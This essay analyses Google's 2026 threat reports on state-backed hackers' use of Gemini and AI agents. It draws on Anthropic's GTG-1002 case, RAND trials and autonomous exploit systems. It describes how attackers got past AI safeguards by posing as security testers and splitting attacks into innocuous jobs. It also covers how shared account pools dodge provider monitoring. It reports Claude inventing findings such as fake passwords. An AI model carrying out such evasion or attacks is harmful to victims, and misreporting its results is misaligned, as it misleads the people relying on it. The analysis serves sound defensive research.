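"Essential" is still too strong. APT41 and APT42 were breaking into networks years before Gemini existed, and GTIG gave no example of an operation that failed because a group lost its accounts. GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, sounded less sure in an interview about the report, telling CyberScoop that "nobody's got everything completely worked out." CyberScoop added that many countries still seemed to be testing where AI helped more than it hindered. A group at that stage could probably manage without a chatbot, even if it uses one every day.

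### Speed, volume, quality and new abilities

A chatbot might let a hacking group finish a task sooner, attack more targets, do the work better, or do something it could not do before. Both of GTIG's claims can be true because a group can gain a great deal in speed, volume and quality without acquiring any new ability.

Suppose a group sends tailored messages to 20 people a month and one in 20 opens the attachment. The group gets one victim a month. If a chatbot halves the work, the group can write to 40 people and expect two victims. If the messages also become good enough to fool one person in ten, the group can expect four. GTIG could correctly call this a productivity gain, even though the number of victims would quadruple.

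*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) models risk with separate factors for the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. Because GTIG's judgment is about established groups, it has little bearing on the number of attackers, which could grow if AI let a government set up a hacking team with fewer experts.

Faster work does not always produce more victims, though. If writing messages takes a tenth of a group's time, a chatbot that wrote them instantly would free enough time for only about 11% more attacks. The gain is much larger if the chatbot helps with the step that limits how many attacks the group can run.

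In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for these bottlenecks. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that GTIG had catalogued, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. To find the stages that require the most resources from attackers, they used Mandiant's records of break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage requires. Then they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges that required the skills used in those stages.

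The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones and four of the eight easy ones, but only four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution (a 40% success rate) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities.

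This result only weakly supports what GTIG wrote a year later. The model worked alone and could run only 30 commands per challenge, while a hacker who uses Gemini as an adviser can correct a mistyped command in seconds. Google had also released stronger models by late 2025. The method remains more useful than the result because it measures AI's help against the effort a particular step takes. GTIG's February report included no such measurement for the groups.

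The 12,000 attempts are the closest figure to a public total for the misuse GTIG has recorded, but they do not measure how much state hackers used Gemini. Rodriguez and colleagues did not define an attempt or break the figure down by group. They also described the same cases as "AI involvement in cyber incidents", which sounds more serious than an attempt to use AI.

### From a prompt to a successful attack

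Gemini contributes to a successful attack only if a hacker gets a useful answer, uses it in an operation, and succeeds at least partly because of it. Google's logs contain the prompt and the answer, but only hints about whether the answer was useful, such as a follow-up question about the next step. Once the hacker copies the text into an email or a program, GTIG has to find the operation by other means and match it to the conversation.

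GTIG's finding that hackers used AI at all stages of an attack mostly describes their prompts. GTIG's charts sort each group's requests by stage, so a question about copying files out of a network counts towards data theft even if the hacker never stole anything.

The table shows how far GTIG's published evidence goes for six groups.

| Group | Furthest point documented | Basis | What is missing |
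|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | Probable use in an operation | It attacked all the accounts it had researched | What Gemini contributed; whether anyone fell for the phishing |
| TEMP.Hex | Useful answer, with a possible link to an operation | It compiled details on people in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets | Whether it attacked the same people |
| APT42 | Useful answer | GTIG wrote that AI "significantly" augmented its research and deception | An attack that used the results |
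| APT41 (likely) | Useful answer | GTIG wrote that Gemini sped up its work on malicious tools | An attack that used the tools |
| UNC795 | Useful answer, inferred | It came back several days a week | What Gemini told it |
| APT31 | Prompt, with a useful answer implied | GTIG wrote that the activity automated intelligence gathering | Gemini's answers; any break-in |

GTIG did not document a successful attack for any of the six groups. UNC6418 comes closest, but GTIG has not attributed it to a government. For the five groups that GTIG links to a state, the public evidence shows at most that Gemini gave a useful answer or that its use was loosely connected to an operation. GTIG may know more than it published, since it has good reasons to protect victims and ongoing investigations.

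GTIG also published no usage totals, no estimates of time saved, no success rates and no comparison with the same groups working without AI. The comparison would be the most valuable, because a group that attacks more people this year than last may have started using Gemini, but it may also have hired staff or received new orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that threat reports in general rarely allow anyone to be confident that AI caused a trend.

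Google knows when it closed each account, so it is better placed than most to compare how many new phishing campaigns a group launched in the months before and after. The group might switch to another company's model, which would make the comparison less clear. But if the number of campaigns barely changed, that would be a good reason to stop calling Gemini essential.

### What Google can see and what it sells

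The most advanced work may happen on models that Google cannot monitor. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) offers some reassurance. It reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers used language models to speed up their work but "rarely for novel attacks", so Google's findings are not peculiar to Gemini. But none of the three companies can see what hackers do with models on their own machines.

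Mandiant's investigations, GTIG's other source of evidence, are more helpful here because they cover break-ins regardless of which model the attackers used. A radically new method might turn up in a victim's network even if nobody saw the prompts behind it. However, Mandiant can investigate only attacks that someone discovers, and investigators might not realise that AI had played a part.

GTIG's cases also probably include too many careless groups, because those are easier to find. The careful groups it missed could be doing more with AI, or they could be avoiding hosted chatbots. But a group can be careless with its accounts and still be skilled. APT41 has kept access to large companies for long periods, so its use of Gemini is evidence about capable hackers too.

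Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells both AI and protection against hackers. "Essential tools" makes the threat sound serious, which helps sell security products, while "no breakthrough" makes Gemini sound safe to release. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) that the report looked like "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. He also warned that Google might be liable for damage by hackers it knew were using its models. That risk gives Google a reason to keep quiet about misuse, or at least to play it down.

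Kolochenko's criticism is partly misdirected, because he objected to the idea that AI is all-powerful in hacking, which GTIG had not suggested. He and GTIG largely agree, and he accepted that AI can speed up "some simple processes" even for state-backed groups.

Google's wording became stronger in its marketing. The February report described hackers as "beginning to show interest in building" AI agents. Six days later, in Google's newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Hultquist wrote that APT31 was using experimental agents to automate its reconnaissance, and the newsletter stated that hackers had "begun to develop" such capabilities. It cited the same examples as the report and also promoted Google's own AI agents for finding and fixing software flaws. In November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also combined a warning with an advertisement, this time for a defence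 product built on Gemini. GTIG's descriptions of individual cases are a better guide than the summaries around them, and the February cases contain no obvious breakthrough.

### Anthropic's case and the meaning of "breakthrough"

A group can greatly increase its capabilities without doing anything that GTIG would call a breakthrough. The best example was already public when GTIG wrote its February report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

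The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each job looked legitimate alone, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude carried out the jobs with ordinary, freely available security tools. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking and deciding which data to take.

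Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would have needed "a team of about 10 folks" without Claude.

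The percentage covers running the attacks but not building the framework. People did that work, which Klein called the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Outside experts had further doubts. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces others could use to look for the same attackers. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

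Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model. She would have expected them to build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. If she is right that a more secretive group would build its own model, neither Anthropic nor Google would see the group using it.

These doubts are mostly about how much Claude contributed, but the gain would be large even if it contributed much less than claimed. If one operator with Claude did the work of three people instead of ten, a hacking unit could still run about three times as many campaigns with the same staff. Beaumont is right that the techniques were not new. Anthropic wrote that the framework combined existing tools "rather than novel capabilities", but still called the campaign "a fundamental shift" in how advanced hackers use AI.

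GTG-1002 used no new technique, but it may still have achieved a breakthrough if a large enough increase in volume can "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". GTIG did not explain how it would classify the case. It may have thought the campaign fell short, or it may have counted only what it had observed itself.

The case also helps explain why the evidence on Gemini is so limited. Claude ran the commands, so the results came back through Anthropic's systems and its investigators could follow the attacks to the end. When a hacker asks a chatbot for advice and then carries out the attack without it, the provider sees much less. GTIG's failure to document a successful attack is therefore only weak evidence that Gemini helped little.

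### Experiments with and without AI

Researchers can make the comparison that GTIG could not by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. RAND ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, which overlaps with the period covered by GTIG's February judgment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. RAND split 157 people into two halves, one with access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one without. The participants, some novices and some with technical experience, attempted three complete attack chains.

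| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in the table could be due to chance, since the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, so it may have taught them the basics or encouraged them to keep going. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups.

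Even if technical participants gained less than novices, a competition held in November 2025 suggests that experienced state hackers might gain more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* described NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 hacking challenges, and compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams, whose members supervised the agents, completed significantly more challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams made sizeable gains, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

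Hack The Box, the training company that ran the event, called it the largest controlled comparison of its kind. But the teams registered as either human-only or AI-assisted, so the two groups may have differed in skill before they started. RAND's trial was much smaller but better designed.

Both results may be right, because the studies tested different ways of using AI. RAND's participants talked to chatbots, which can explain the basics to a beginner. NeuroGrid's teams ran agents connected to hacking tools, and someone has to notice when an agent is following a false lead. GTG-1002 had the same problem when Claude invented passwords. If this explanation is correct, experienced state hackers had more to gain from agents than from the question-and-answer use that GTIG mostly saw on Gemini.

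The evidence is clearer for phishing. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, an AI tool matched human experts in a fraction of the time, so an expert would work faster with it but not better. APT42's hackers write in foreign languages, so the tool could also improve the quality of their messages.

Gemini very probably helped the groups in GTIG's February report save time on research, translation and code. It probably also improved APT42's messages, and it may have helped groups use tools that were new to them. It is unknown whether they attacked more people as a result. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that AI companies and threat analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to attacks, which would make that question easier to answer. There was no public evidence that any group had used Gemini to do something that skilled hackers could not already do, so GTIG's judgment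 that it had seen no breakthrough was reasonable in February 2026. However, that judgment does not indicate how large the ordinary gains were.

### What AI could do later in 2026

RAND's trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. RAND's participants with chatbots had almost always failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

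One model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The researchers also changed both the models and the way of using them, so it is impossible to say how much each mattered. Still, anyone who could install a publicly available program could now do what most of the trial's participants could not.

By December 2026, AI could break into a much harder target. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*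 (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A hacker using the public version would face those safeguards and any defences the victim had. None of these models was available to the groups in late 2025, so the results do not show that GTIG was wrong about the groups. However, GTIG itself later described "industrial-scale" use of AI in May 2026 and a "significant threshold" in November.

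Neither RAND's challenges nor Zero Energy included a security team trying to catch the intruder. That omission matters a lot for espionage, where a group may want to stay hidden for years. Maschmeyer (2026) argued that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. Gemini's relatively high score for avoiding detection in the DeepMind study is slight evidence against this, but that study used a weak model and few challenges. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders. Such tests are more expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

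## May to November 2026: from assistant to autonomous agent

The state-backed hackers in Google's February 2026 report mostly asked a chatbot for help and then did the work themselves. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that a language model could now be "an active participant" in an attack, running tools and making tactical decisions. It also said hackers were moving to the "industrial-scale application" of generative AI.

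GTIG used the phrase "industrial-scale" without publishing any totals. Later in the report, it applied the phrase to the way hackers obtain AI, through automated sign-ups and shared accounts. These methods are good evidence that some hackers want more access to AI than one ordinary account provides, but they do not show how many attacks the hackers carried out with it.

The May report also does not repeat a central judgment from February, that state-backed hackers had achieved no breakthrough capability, though GTIG did not withdraw it. The report uses the word "breakthrough" only about propaganda and attempts to defeat the core security of leading models.

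### Relay networks and router flaws

The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices. A haulage company might use a similar application to manage the tablets in its lorries, but APT27's code sent traffic through three devices in a row, while an ordinary virtual private network usually uses one. It also supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units.

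GTIG concluded from these details that the application was probably for running an "operational relay box" network, a set of devices through which hackers route their traffic to hide its origin. If the devices contain SIM cards, an attack appears to come from an ordinary mobile customer. Analysts often group attacks by the internet addresses they come from, so a well-run relay network makes attribution harder, including for GTIG.

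Gemini helped APT27 with ordinary programming that the group could have done on its own. But a tool like this can stay useful for longer than a phishing email, because the group can reuse the same network across operations.

UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and used it to research flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use the Odette file transfer protocol. The example GTIG published was about finding router flaws that let an attacker run commands without logging in. GTIG discussed UNC2814 alongside Chinese and North Korean clusters but did not state which country it came from.

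In January 2025, the groups had mostly researched flaws that others had already reported. Auditing a router's files could reveal a new flaw. The user in GTIG's example claimed to have already extracted those files, which takes some skill, so Gemini was probably assisting someone who knew the subject. GTIG did not report that UNC2814 found any flaws this way.

GTIG's strongest claim in May about a state group's capabilities concerned North Korea's APT45, which Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes as a military group. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published exploits worked. GTIG wrote that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". GTIG was therefore claiming that AI did more than save the group time on work it would have done anyway. However, GTIG did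 not name the model, and "impractical" implies that a large enough team could still have done the work by hand.

Other hackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws. Someone had packaged the collection for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The examples of past mistakes are meant to help a model recognise similar ones in new code.

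### AI agents aimed at real companies

In February, the only known link between APT31 and the tool Hexstrike was a made-up scenario the group had given Gemini. By May, GTIG had analysed a suspected Chinese actor's use of Hexstrike and a second tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform.

The actor connected Hexstrike to a memory system that recorded facts about the target and how those facts were related. If a scan finds a forgotten web server, the agent can store its address, look up what it has recorded about the company and choose a tool to examine the server more closely. An agent without such a memory may repeat scans or lose track of what it has found. Strix divides the work among several agents and tests whether suspected flaws are real. The testing is useful because language models sometimes invent findings, as Claude did in the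 Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

GTIG said these tools find systems and check flaws with little human oversight. It reported no break-in at either company and did not say which model ran the agents, so the case is evidence that a probable Chinese group used agents, but not that it used Gemini.

Gemini acted as an agent in PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET had discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The malware used these instructions to keep itself running, and GTIG thought its developers had designed it to pursue other goals too. But GTIG did not attribute PROMPTSPY to any government. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it and found no app containing it in the Google Play store.

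### A zero-day that AI helped to find

In the most widely reported case from May, GTIG found that well-known criminal hackers were planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, the first such case it had identified. It did not believe that the model was Gemini.

The exploit targeted a popular tool for administering computers. It bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that skipped a necessary check.

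Automated testing tools are poor at finding this kind of mistake. Many of them check for crashes or unsafe handling of user input, and here the program ran exactly as written. The flaw is like an office requiring everyone to show a badge while also telling the guard to let in anyone carrying a toolbox. Each instruction looks fine alone, but someone who reads both can see that the second defeats the first, and language models can read code in this way.

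The exploit's code contained long explanatory notes and an invented severity score, which people seldom add to tools they write for themselves. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for a script. GTIG's case that AI discovered the flaw therefore depends partly on its being a type that models are good at finding.

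GTIG worked with the tool's maker and thought it might have prevented the attack. GTIG's John Hultquist said the findings were probably the "tip of the iceberg", according to Claims Journal (2026). He was referring to both criminals and state-backed hackers, but the only AI-built zero-day GTIG had found belonged to criminals.

### September: state groups design agents while criminals run one

GTIG published its next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September. The state-backed groups it covered varied widely in how far they had moved from prompting to autonomy.

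According to Ynet, APT42, by then called CALANQUE ION, was using language models to help develop attack infrastructure. It was also experimenting with reverse engineering software licensing systems (working out how they function without the original source code) to get around corporate defences. It may have wanted unlicensed copies of security products to test its malware against, but neither Ynet nor other outlets explained how the licensing work would help it get around those defences.

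Ynet wrote that the Iranian group used several models, including Gemini, but did not specify which model the group used for which task. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) links Gemini to finding email addresses, researching targets and translating, much as in February. It is therefore unclear whether the group's newer work involved Gemini.

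The evidence is clearer for one Chinese espionage group. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the group sought Gemini's help in designing a framework that could observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out tasks such as checking which services a computer offers. A second Chinese group queried several models while trying to build a pipeline to automate both the break-in and what follows it. The models wrote exploit scripts and phishing messages and fixed errors.

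Both groups were still designing or experimenting. Unlike a translated email, though, an agent is a tool that a group can often connect to another company's model or to one on its own machines. Google could then have a full record of the design work but no record of the attacks.

Other Chinese groups kept using models as assistants. TEMP.Hex, now called BASIN CASTLE, used them to profile targets, write disguised malware and get help with commands to run after a break-in. APT24, now called RAVINE CASTLE, used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to developing attack tools. These requests covered more of an attack than TEMP.Hex's earlier research on people in Pakistan, but GTIG had been describing the same kind of use since January 2025.

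Criminals had gone further. After getting into a company's cloud system, an attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. In under six hours, the attacker used it to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations and people. The system scanned for targets, fixed its own errors and changed its network addresses with little human input.

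When APT41 used Gemini for troubleshooting in February, it had to describe a problem, read the answer and try it. In the criminal campaign, the AI did all of that itself, so the attack could continue while the attacker did something else, and could finish before a security team had read the first alert. None of the coverage identifies the chatbot the attacker used.

SecurityWeek attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for planting malicious code in software that other developers use. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) and Ynet both left the attacker unnamed and discussed TeamPCP separately. SecurityWeek therefore probably merged two cases. Nobody attributed the campaign to a state.

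Hultquist told The Hacker News that criminals would be drawn to attacks "faster than we can respond to". This fits his view in February that AI would help criminals more than spies.

### What the November threshold was

By autumn, agents had become a practical problem for defenders. On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). It gives guidance to organisations facing "machine-speed intrusions" by hackers who use ready-made agent frameworks. The security industry develops such frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to try to break into its systems.

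On 16 November, GTIG published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Otto, hackers had crossed that threshold by fully automating how they find and exploit vulnerabilities, "without a human in the loop for the first time".

The evidence came from a system that GTIG called exploit_agent, which researchers found on an exposed server. The system monitored widely used software for updates. When a developer released a fix, it compared the old and new code to identify the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it at computers that had not installed the update.

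Skilled hackers have long compared updates by hand, but the work now took less time. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a program and 100 of them install a given fix each day. If a hacker takes five days to write an exploit, 500 organisations will still be exposed, compared with 950 if a system writes it in half a day. The system can also work on many programs at once, including at night and on weekends.

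Otto's article describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. GTIG's phrase is narrower and covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, and it is unclear whether the AI ran those without help. Someone also had to set up the system and give it access to models. The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026) reported that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if a person started the system and then left it to run.

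It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server contained data stolen from victims, so some of the operator's attacks had succeeded. But Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Google acknowledged that such tools leave recognisable traces and that some of their exploits fail. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

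GTIG also counted 22 zero-days that hackers exploited in August, compared with a monthly average of 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. The rise covers only one month, and investigators may have become better at spotting such attacks. It also has no direct connection to exploit_agent, which started from flaws that developers had already fixed.

### Whether a state-backed group crossed it

GTIG did not connect exploit_agent to any government, and the coverage does not identify the models exploit_agent used, so this case is not evidence that state hackers used Gemini.

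The November report included state-linked activity. Otto mentions a Chinese group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. The group may be one of those in the September report. GTIG had also seen the agent frameworks Cairn and PentAGI used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed and criminal groups were both increasingly adopting multi-agent systems. Groups can adopt such systems without letting them run attacks unattended.

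Other companies had stronger evidence about Cairn. On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers using Cairn to break into organisations autonomously. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the attackers spoke Chinese and gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. Unit 42 listed the Chinese model DeepSeek among its report's topics, which suggests but does not prove that DeepSeek ran the agents. The targets would interest a government, but the attackers' language is not enough to identify a sponsor.

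Amazon's threat analysts found a Cairn server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held the operator's instructions and the AI's output. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that the operator had supplied a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and the goal of gaining control of a computer. Over about 48 hours in September, the agents planned and adjusted the attacks without the operator choosing each step. Some operations failed. One operation ran to 148 actions over about 16 hours.

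Amazon had high confidence that the agents had found and exploited a zero-day. If Amazon is right, they did more than exploit_agent, which needed a published fix to work from. GTIG had earlier judged novelty against what was already public, and an unreported flaw is new by that standard. The case also casts some doubt on GTIG's claim of a "first", since it dates from early September and the coverage gives no dates for exploit_agent's attacks.

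Amazon attributed the activity, with only moderate confidence, to a "Chinese-nexus" actor, a term that can cover a government team, a contractor or someone with looser ties. The universities were outside mainland China, which would suit an espionage group, but universities also attract criminals because many of their systems are old and open.

| Case | Who was behind it | Model | How far the AI went |
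|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike and Strix (May) | Suspected Chinese actor | Not named | Searched two companies' systems for flaws |
| Agent framework (September) | Chinese espionage group | Gemini | Helped with the design |
| Automated pipeline (September) | Another Chinese group | Several | Wrote parts of an experimental system |
| Six-hour campaign (September) | Criminals | Not named | Built and ran the theft of credentials |
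| exploit_agent (November) | Unidentified Russian speaker | Commercial and self-hosted | Found flaws from updates and exploited them |
| Cairn against universities (November, from Amazon) | Chinese-nexus actor, moderate confidence | Not named | Found and exploited an apparent zero-day |

Only one row clearly involves a state-linked group using Gemini, and in that case Gemini helped to design an agent. The best-attributed case of a state using AI to run attacks is still the one Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Chinese hackers used Claude but approved the most important steps themselves. A state-backed group had probably crossed GTIG's threshold by November, given Amazon's findings and how easy the frameworks are to obtain, but nobody had published an attribution firm enough to confirm it.

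### What Google loses when groups change how they get AI

During 2026, some groups moved from ordinary accounts to pools of shared accounts or to models they ran privately. Both changes weaken the evidence behind Google's reporting.

The cases from November 2025 showed that a long history of requests can reveal an intrusion even when each request looks innocent. A pool of shared accounts breaks up that history. Suppose a group asks 30 questions about one ministry's network, and a relay service spreads them over 15 accounts that hundreds of other people also use. Each account then holds about two of the group's questions among many from strangers, and all the questions reach Google from the relay's address.

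Closing accounts becomes less effective for the same reason. Closing one of the 15 accounts does little to slow the group if software can open another within minutes. It may also cut off people who bought cheap access and have nothing to do with hacking. If the account is stolen, its owner is also a victim. Matthews reported that some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day when hackers used their cloud accounts to run AI.

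GTIG suggested that AI companies look for the network traces of relay services. This could expose a whole pool of accounts at once, which would hurt a group more than losing a single account. But it identifies the relay, not its customers, so Google might stop a state-backed group without knowing it.

When hackers run a model privately, Google has no account to close. The main Chinese example is UNC6508, whose long espionage campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions in North America GTIG had described in June. Ynet presents the group's use of open models inside victims' cloud systems as established, but The Hacker News wrote that GTIG only suspected it. A victim may still notice an unfamiliar program using its most expensive computers.

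A fall in state hackers' visible use of Gemini would therefore be hard to interpret, because they might be using less AI or Google might be seeing less of their use. Investigations of break-ins can provide some of the missing evidence. But the best evidence about agents in November came from servers that hackers had carelessly left exposed, so analysts know much less about hackers who secure their servers.

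### What remained of the February judgment

The part about agents became outdated fastest. GTIG had described hackers as "beginning to show interest" in building agents, and within three months it reported that hackers were using them against two companies. By November, its headline was about autonomous attacks.

GTIG's wider conclusion, that it had seen no breakthrough capability among state-backed groups, is less clearly outdated. Criminals ran the six-hour campaign, and GTIG did not link exploit_agent to any state. Amazon's case is the strongest evidence against the conclusion, but it depends on an attribution made with moderate confidence and has no known connection to Gemini.

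The judgment still fits the public evidence on state-backed groups' use of Gemini. Between May and November, these groups used the model to write relay software, research routers, translate, fix code and plan an automated framework. In no published case did Gemini run a state group's attack or supply an exploit that skilled hackers could not have written. The planned framework comes closest to an exception, because if the group finished it, Gemini would have helped create a system that can carry out attacks with far less human labour.

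The distinction between a productivity gain and a breakthrough has held up less well. In November, Hultquist said that most attackers "aren't using new groundbreaking methods" and were still exploiting known flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale. GTIG nevertheless called the change a significant threshold, accepting that enough speed can alter the threat even when the techniques are old. That makes the missing figures on how much time Gemini saved state-backed groups more important than they seemed in February.
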